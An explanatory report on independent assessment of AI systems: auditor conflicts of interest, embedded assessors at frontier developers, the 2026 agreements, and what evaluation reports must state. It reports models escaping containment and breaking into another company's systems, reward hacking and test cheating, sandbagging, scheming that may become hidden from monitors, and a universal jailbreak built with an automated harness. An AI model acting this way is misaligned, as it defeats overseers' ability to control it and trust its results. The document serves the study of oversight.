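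The trials are weaker evidence of whether the method works. The researchers used the first trial to develop the maturity matrix and revise the interview questions, so they tried out a finished version only in the second. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. By their own grading scheme, they arguably had too little access in both trials. Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the method and mostly found it sound and usable, though one considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in AI assurance, was among the funders.

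Two of the experts wanted assessors to have a continuing partnership with the organisation, to help it improve. That would probably make their advice more useful, but it would also give the assessors an interest in keeping the organisation as a client.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the assessor

An assessor can have control over the right decisions and ample access, and still soften its findings because it wants to be invited back. A rule like OpenAI's, that payment never depends on the result, doesn't remove this incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an assessor may still expect a harsh report to lead to losing future work or access. Assessors that decline payment have just as much reason to fear losing access.

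Other industries limit these conflicts with rules that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adapting. One rule caps the share of an auditor's income that may come from a single client, often at 10% or 15%. AI auditors may find this cap hard to meet because there are so few frontier companies. Another rule imposes a waiting period on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

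Market pressure can undermine rules like these. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, its highly polluting plants had to hire and pay a certified auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports and serve a plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

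Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly placed 233 under new terms for two years, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
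- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new terms cut this by about 80%. The pattern was especially clear for particles in chimney smoke. Under the old terms, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Under the new terms, the figures were 39% and 14%, so some false reporting continued.

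Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest firms. Plants under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in emissions. It also says that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice.

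Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped on its own. The economists also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Would it work for AI?

The conflict of interest is much the same, and repeat checks may work even better for AI than for plant emissions. In Gujarat, the second reading typically came ten days after the first, when the plant's emissions could have changed. The retailer can save the tested version of its assistant, so a second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the conversations under nearly identical conditions.

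Other parts would be harder to copy. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas most AI assessment is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its assigned assessor can do without one. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because the regulator punished them once it had accurate readings, but a critical report on an AI system may lead to no penalty.

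The auditors in Gujarat also measured a fixed set of pollutants against a legal limit by a standard procedure, whereas an AI assessor who wants to please a client can choose easy cases or give up early on an attack and still report only true figures. Repeating the same test would not reveal this, so the second assessor would have to review the method as well, or attack the system independently.

Outside assessors are scarcer in frontier AI than auditors were in Gujarat, where more auditors volunteered for the experiment than it could use. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Assessors also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where getting to know a client is expensive. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to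 protect their reputations, but that recent American experience shows this incentive isn't enough without oversight.

A less drastic change would separate paying the assessor from choosing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers as possible payers. Insurers are promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. The paper finds little evidence on how well these funding arrangements work and recommends none of them yet, though its third assurance level would already require the money to come from someone other than the company. Several retailers with similar assistants could do this on a small scale by paying into a common fund that appoints each one's assessor for a fixed term.

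### The case for letting developers choose

Developers choose assessors partly for security reasons. The system versions that assessors most need, those without refusals or filters, are also the most useful to criminals, and an assessor's notes on bypassing safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore argues that assessors should prove they can protect sensitive material before receiving it, and should receive only the minimum they need. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

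The second reason is that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with the skill to draw out a model's full abilities. A badly chosen assessor could miss a danger and create false confidence. Developers also have to provide staff for each assessment, so they can't accept every qualified applicant.

These are good reasons to screen assessors, but weaker reasons to let the company under test choose its own assessor. An accreditation body could check security and skill once, and someone else could then choose from the approved list. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can handle most of the security risk. The model can stay on the company's servers, accounts can expire automatically, and assessors can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The shortage of assessors is a more serious obstacle, because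 when only two or three are qualified for a given risk, it makes little difference who chooses among them.

### Who gets the chance to assess

The shortage is partly due to how access to models is distributed, since people become good assessors by testing them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it depends on. It applies the distinction to 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa and to three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes.

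In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design of their tests never had more than partial independence. Three teams, for example, designed their own language benchmarks but relied on credits from technology companies to run them, and one had to combine five short-term sources. The two teams with a high level of independence controlled both the design and the infrastructure. One of them used its university's hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding, so the cost need not be high. This result is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but it does show that teams with good ideas and borrowed access still lack control over infrastructure. None of the benchmark teams had documented access to commercial models before release, so their findings came too late to influence the release decision.

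The joint exercises divided the work similarly, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the agent tests, but the published records show no model run by Kenya in any exercise. They show none run by Canada either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain which countries ran models. The records can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

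In the agent tests, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team could read the Kiswahili answers and was well placed to notice grading errors, but the lead institutes had built the graders and set the scoring rules.

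## Assessors who work inside the developer

An assessor could test the retailer's refund assistant without visiting the retailer, because the assistant fails in conversations with customers and a good copy of the system reproduces most of those failures. Frontier developers are harder to test from outside, because their own staff use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and train other models. An outsider who receives only the finished model sees none of that work. Embedded assessors therefore work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

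*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The next assessment came after OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved.

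### Why a finished model may be too little to test

Two months after the accident, Apollo Research argued that external testing is meaningful only if embedded evaluators have the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often received a model's final checkpoint, the saved version meant for release, shortly before the public did. Apollo's first point is that some of the gravest risks can arise long before then, while only the company's staff are using the model. It cites the Hugging Face incident, which happened too early in development for any test of a final checkpoint to catch.

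A final checkpoint can also look better than the versions before it. Charnock and colleagues describe how signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, may increase during training and then disappear. The model may have stopped writing down the reasoning behind its scheming, or learned to phrase it innocently.

Both points support earlier access more than they support placing assessors in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can offer mid-training checkpoints over the same kind of remote connection as a released model, cheaply and without delaying the release.

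Apollo's next premise is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on its model. Suppose two companies use the same model internally. One company's staff investigate every alert within an hour, while the other's leave alerts unread for weeks. Any test of the model alone will give the same result for both, though the second company is running the greater risk.

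The need to test AI systems in their context of use is the best reason for assessors to work on site. METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for a remote assessor, but those systems change constantly, and the assessor would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate.

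The remaining premise is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during part of its training. These figures cover only what the model wrote, so they don't show how often it suspected a test without mentioning it.

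An embedded assessor can partly avoid this problem by reading records of the model's real work for employees, where there is no test to recognise. The model may still suspect that someone is monitoring it, so the records are better evidence than a test, but still imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness*, from IAPS, a policy institute that does not sell evaluations, agrees that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests. It recommends standard access for independent evaluators, which need not mean embedding them.

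A company could also leave all of this to its own safety staff. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their training runs far better than an outsider could, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models and that companies don't compete on those skills. An outside body can develop them once and use them at several companies, if those companies give it access.

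### Security, cost and closeness

Companies worry that embedded assessors will learn their secrets. An assessor may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, or hear from an employee about a concern that hasn't reached management. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, for example, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. An AI company could similarly issue its own laptops to assessors, log what they do and check any material they take away.

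On-site work may be safer than remote access, because a remote assessor needs login details that work over the internet, and a thief could use them to reach the model. Companies that don't want visitors can still use remote evaluations, for which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an assessor with a strict waiting period before joining a competitor could pose less risk of taking knowledge there than an employee who can move directly.

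Assessors also have confidential information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of test sets that an evaluator withholds from developers so that the tests remain valid. Embedding assessors in the company probably makes such test sets harder to protect, because the assessors run them on the company's machines while the company logs the activity.

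Developers also fear for their reputations. An assessor may discover that a safeguard the company has publicly praised does not work, and a court may then demand the assessor's records. In the United States, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared after a data breach. While embedding is voluntary, a company that admits assessors takes on a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies will largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of the assessment is to find such problems.

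Hosting assessors mostly takes staff time, since someone at the company has to vet them, set up their accounts and answer their questions, much as for new employees. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to be much larger, and note that the Hugging Face incident caused OpenAI, in its own words, "great cost and delays to frontier research". The incident supports their view only if an embedded assessor would have found the weakness in time, which nobody can show. Assessors also give up work they could have done elsewhere, and because so few qualified people are available, each one who moves into a company's offices may leave another model untested before release.

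The hardest objection to answer is that assessors who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to like them, trust them or want to work with them. Assessment bodies can rotate their assessors or have colleagues outside the company review the findings. But rotation loses some of the knowledge of the company that made embedding worthwhile.

Supporters of embedding often compare it to nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Unlike those inspectors, who have a legal right to be there, AI assessors work inside the developer by invitation, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with it.

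### How METR assessed four companies

METR's exercise in February and March 2026 shows how much an assessor can learn while barely embedded in the developer. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside frontier companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also told METR what the models could do, how quickly their AI was improving, and how their staff used and monitored AI. Much of this information came through a detailed questionnaire. METR wrote the questions, so the companies could not choose which topics to discuss, though they still wrote the answers.

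METR then ran its own evaluations on the internal models and publicly available ones. It combined the results with the companies' answers, their published safety documents and other research. It also used findings from its employee's three weeks at Anthropic, a separate project that an Anthropic staff member had initiated.

METR reached its conclusion by sorting the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions agents could take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A risk needs all three, so a capable agent with no tendency to misbehave is less worrying, as is a badly behaved one that can't get past the safeguards.

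METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published. It then wrote the public report, which covers the industry as a whole. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and depth of access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it had reason to present the exercise favourably. The claim is still plausible because METR's earlier reports mostly examined a single model around the time of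 its release.

METR could test the models itself, but for monitoring and internal use it relied largely on what the companies told it. Anthropic was the only company where a METR staff member had tested part of the monitoring from the inside. The exercise therefore supports the case for asking companies about their procedures, but it does not show how often their answers would prove accurate if checked.

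METR is unusually frank that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving its information. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't use them to tell which company was the most careful.

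### The agreements of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, AI companies quickly began to support embedding external assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded reviewers "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

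AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed on 18 September. The signatories ask for independence from the company, several assessors with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some had a direct interest in the terms, including the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that later became one of OpenAI's assessors, and a member of METR's policy staff.

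Charnock and colleagues compare assessors with a continuous presence, like the one Amodei promised, to the US bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce and Apollo published their own accounts.

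| Agreement or pledge | What it covers | Staff and duration | Access | Control and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei's pledge) | Whether the company follows its stated safety practices | An outside team with no end date | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Apollo can explain publicly how restrictions affected its work |
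| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date | Two assessments planned, the second on monitoring and agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work, and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; Transluce can appeal as far as a board committee |
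| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Amodei promised broad access for one team, while OpenAI has given several organisations narrower tasks. Each approach meets a different condition in the open letter. OpenAI's approach offers more kinds of expertise, and one assessor's mistake is less likely to affect the whole assessment. But assessors with separate tasks may miss a problem that none of the tasks covers. Charnock and colleagues recommend examining at least monitoring, alignment, and the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do. OpenAI's four agreements concentrate on the first two, although the Hugging Face incident began with a containment failure.

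Short fixed terms may also leave assessors too little time. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the incident, but needed six to clarify questions and correct limitations in earlier versions of their report. Even then, they could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Transluce's six weeks may also be too short.

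Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens in a dispute. Disagreements over access, redactions or other terms first go to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the complete findings. Transluce will publicly report which requests for more access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research also relies mainly on publicity for protection, and treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

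Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. But OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve the models, so its work is closer to consulting than to assessing whether the models are safe.

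The autumn agreements are still plans and do not yet show that embedding works. Transluce's team was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. METR published a report on Anthropic in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites it as raising concern about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up developing new models, but does not say that the report came from an embedded assessment. For now, the best evidence on embedding comes from METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six days at OpenAI.

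### Trying to refute the developer's claims

An embedded assessor with broad access could spend months reading documents without reaching a conclusion. To focus the work, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or refute a developer's stated safety claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) set a precedent from outside the company by publishing a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

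Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to develop frontier AI. They all concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
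- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

An assessor could test the claim about training by taking a random sample of the training tasks and checking whether a model could earn a reward by exploiting flaws in them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that its reviews missed some problematic tasks before training began, so this check could well find something. The assessor could test the claim about detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning in the records and counting how many the company's monitors catch.

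These claims are much easier to refute than to verify. One clear attempt at subversion refutes the claim about internal use. But suppose a company's agents have completed a million tasks, and the assessor reads a random 3,000 without finding an attempt. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 attempts. Software could search all million records, but it would miss any subversion it couldn't recognise. The claim about internal use therefore depends on the claim about detection. Likewise, a clean result in the evaluations is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being evaluated.

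OpenAI's pilot with Apollo uses almost the same four claims and examines them in two stages. The assessor therefore wrote the list, which reduces the risk that the developer picks only claims it expects to pass. The list still covers only subversion. If an agent caused damage through an honest mistake, or because someone gave it too many permissions, that would not refute any of the four claims.

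Refuting a claim also does not oblige a company to do anything. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### Does OpenAI's pilot meet Altman's pledge?

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics said in November that the pilot fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack channels, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive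 conversation.

Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Charnock and colleagues also say that staff conversations, meetings and messaging channels contain information that formal documents leave out, but they note that these channels mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business secrets. That gives OpenAI a reason to limit access to Slack, though it could give assessors access to the channels its safety teams use and keep the others closed.

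OpenAI defends the depth of assessors' access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said that assessors would get "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request formal statements about things they learn informally.

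Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to do it and that the assessors are credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise but hopes to be wrong.

The critics are right that the access fell short of the pledge. "Employee-like" is a loose term, since few employees can see everything in a large company, but in the open letter it reasonably means the access given to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Such staff would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Transluce, which has reason to speak well of its own pilot, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI's point about standards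 explains why it might start cautiously, but not why its chief executive promised more two months earlier. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

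## What a report must state

Suppose the retailer's directors are told only that the refund assistant "performed well in testing." They could take this to mean that it seldom pays a wrong refund, that fraudsters can't trick it, or that customers get the money they are owed. The assessor may have tested only one of these, perhaps on last month's version.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations lists six things that decision makers need from a report: the claim, the test content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation and the validity checks. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a system's strongest performance or worst failure. The list has no separate item for graders, statistical uncertainty, or who chose and paid the assessor. Published results support every item on the list, though OpenAI is not a neutral author, since assessors test its models.

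### The claim and the test content

In UK AISI's tests before release, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, describes an attack of 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI concluded only that the model may be able to attack small networks with weak security and no active defences, once somebody has gained access. A company with its own security team can see from this wording that the result may not apply to it.

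Time horizons are just as easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the experts who set the times were new to each project. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an employee who knows the job well does in a day.

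A test's format can also affect what it shows. The Virology Capabilities Test has models find faults in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, which requires models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and the makers published their recommendation only later. But OpenAI did not warn in the report that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

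A report must also give something to compare its scores with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological test scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favours the model. Even so, comparing the model with experts is more useful for judging the risk than comparing it with earlier Gemini models.

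### The exact system and its safeguards

A report must state which version of a model the assessor tested, because the model's name doesn't identify it. UK AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than the one in its earlier reports. The newer version completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A reader who knew only the name would have assumed the earlier results applied to the new version.

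UK AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded at the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 in the system card. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from a different version or a larger budget, and readers can rule these out only if both reports state the version and budget used.

A report on safeguards must specify which ones were active. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that overcame its cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI discloses this in the system card, which also reports that the final version blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks found by other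 outside attackers. The playbook describes UK AISI's attack but omits the failed check. If the system card had omitted it too, readers might have assumed that UK AISI had approved the update.

### The budget

Testers usually limit an agent's budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The playbook cites a UK AISI test of simulated network attacks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. The playbook doesn't give the starting score or explain what "performance" measured, so readers can't tell how much more of an attack the models completed.

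UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a clearer example of how token limits affect results. Using the institute's shorter cyber tasks, it estimates that the best recent models can complete tasks roughly 2 hours long with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks roughly 14 hours long when given 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and some failures show only that the model ran out of tokens. No model completed the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

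Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a low limit also makes progress look slower. Over the past year, the estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

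An assessor should report results at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the assessor should describe that score as a lower bound.

The cost per successful attack may be more informative than the success rate. Suppose a fraudster's trick works on the refund assistant once in 200 attempts and each attempt costs 10 cents. The fraudster then pays only about $20 for a refund of up to $200, even though the success rate is just 0.5%. UK AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An assessor who calculates this cost at only one budget may therefore overestimate it.

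### Harness and elicitation

A report must describe the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. In OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work to keep the important parts during a long task. If a report gave only the model and the token limit, readers could mistake a limit of the harness for a limit of the model.

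The attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards also depended on a harness. UK AISI's testers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that inserted their jailbreak into each request and kept using it after the safeguards blocked an answer. Someone typing one prompt at a time might have judged the same safeguards adequate. Conversely, the playbook warns that testers with too large a budget may overstate how likely or severe a problem is. A shop's AI assistant may withstand ordinary fraudsters but fail against a government laboratory, and that failure would matter little to the retailer.

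### Graders and validity checks

METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. A report should therefore state who or what graded the work, the scoring rules, and how often the grades differed from those of human experts. If a model did the grading, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also recommends giving the model's version and its instructions.

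A result can be misleading even when the grader is accurate. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that pass rates don't show how a model solved a task, and that software bugs can distort them. Validity checks look for such problems, including reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. According to the playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

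METR (2026) had an even harder case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
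|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A report that gave only the usual figure would have followed METR's method but made the result look far more certain than it was. METR adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so readers need those details too.

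Evaluators face a similar choice when scoring refusals. SecureBio compared an unreleased model with others on two biology tests. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions but scored higher than the unreleased model on those they answered. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly scores 32% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are excluded. The 32% may badly understate what the model knows, while the 80% may overstate it if the model refused the harder questions. A report should give both scores and the number of refusals.

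### When the model recognises the test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had recognised the test. In 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% without the incentive. In some of these samples, the reasoning identified the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception.

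The 52% can also mislead if a report gives it alone, because it applies to one set of samples from one test. Across Apollo's wider testing, the figure for GPT-5.5 was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. The report should name the set, give the rate in comparable samples without the incentive, and state how strong the signs had to be to count.

It should also state whether the assessor could read the model's reasoning, because the assessor can count only the suspicions of being tested that the model writes down. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that a lower rate of recorded suspicion could mean the model suspects tests less often, or that its suspicions have become "less visible to evaluators". A falling rate may therefore be a change for the worse, even if a report presents it as an improvement. METR has a similar worry about misbehaviour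 in general. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, and would become more concerned if later models showed much less of either, because they might have learned to hide it.

### Rewriting the finding on the refund assistant

The assessor could replace "performed well in testing" with this invented summary:

| Item | What the report states |
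|---|---|
| Claims | The assistant pays wrong refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations. It never sends a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, even under attack. It refuses valid requests no more often than the retailer's human agents. |
| Test content | 3,750 ordinary conversations based on last year's messages, in realistic proportions; 600 attacks; 500 requests for refunds that the policy allows. No photographs. |
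| System | Version 14 of the assistant, with the instructions, refund tool and content filter that will go live, connected to a copy of the payment service. |
| Budget | One attempt at each ordinary or valid request, with up to 20 messages. For the attacks, two testers worked for five days. |
| Elicitation | The attackers knew the assistant's instructions and adapted to its replies. They did not use automated attack software. |
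| Graders | A program compared the payment cards. A model flagged possible wrong refunds, and refund specialists read every conversation it flagged. In calibration, the model caught 80% of real cases. The specialists also confirmed which refusals were wrong. |
| Validity checks | The assessor read 200 conversations chosen at random and found no sign that the assistant had recognised the test. The payment copy failed six times, and the assessor reports the results with and without those conversations. |
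| Results | No confirmed wrong refund, which supports the first claim with 95% confidence. No refund to a wrong card. The assistant refused 31 of the 500 valid requests, and the human agents refused 12. |
| Independence | The retailer chose and paid the assessor, and its own staff did some of the grading. |

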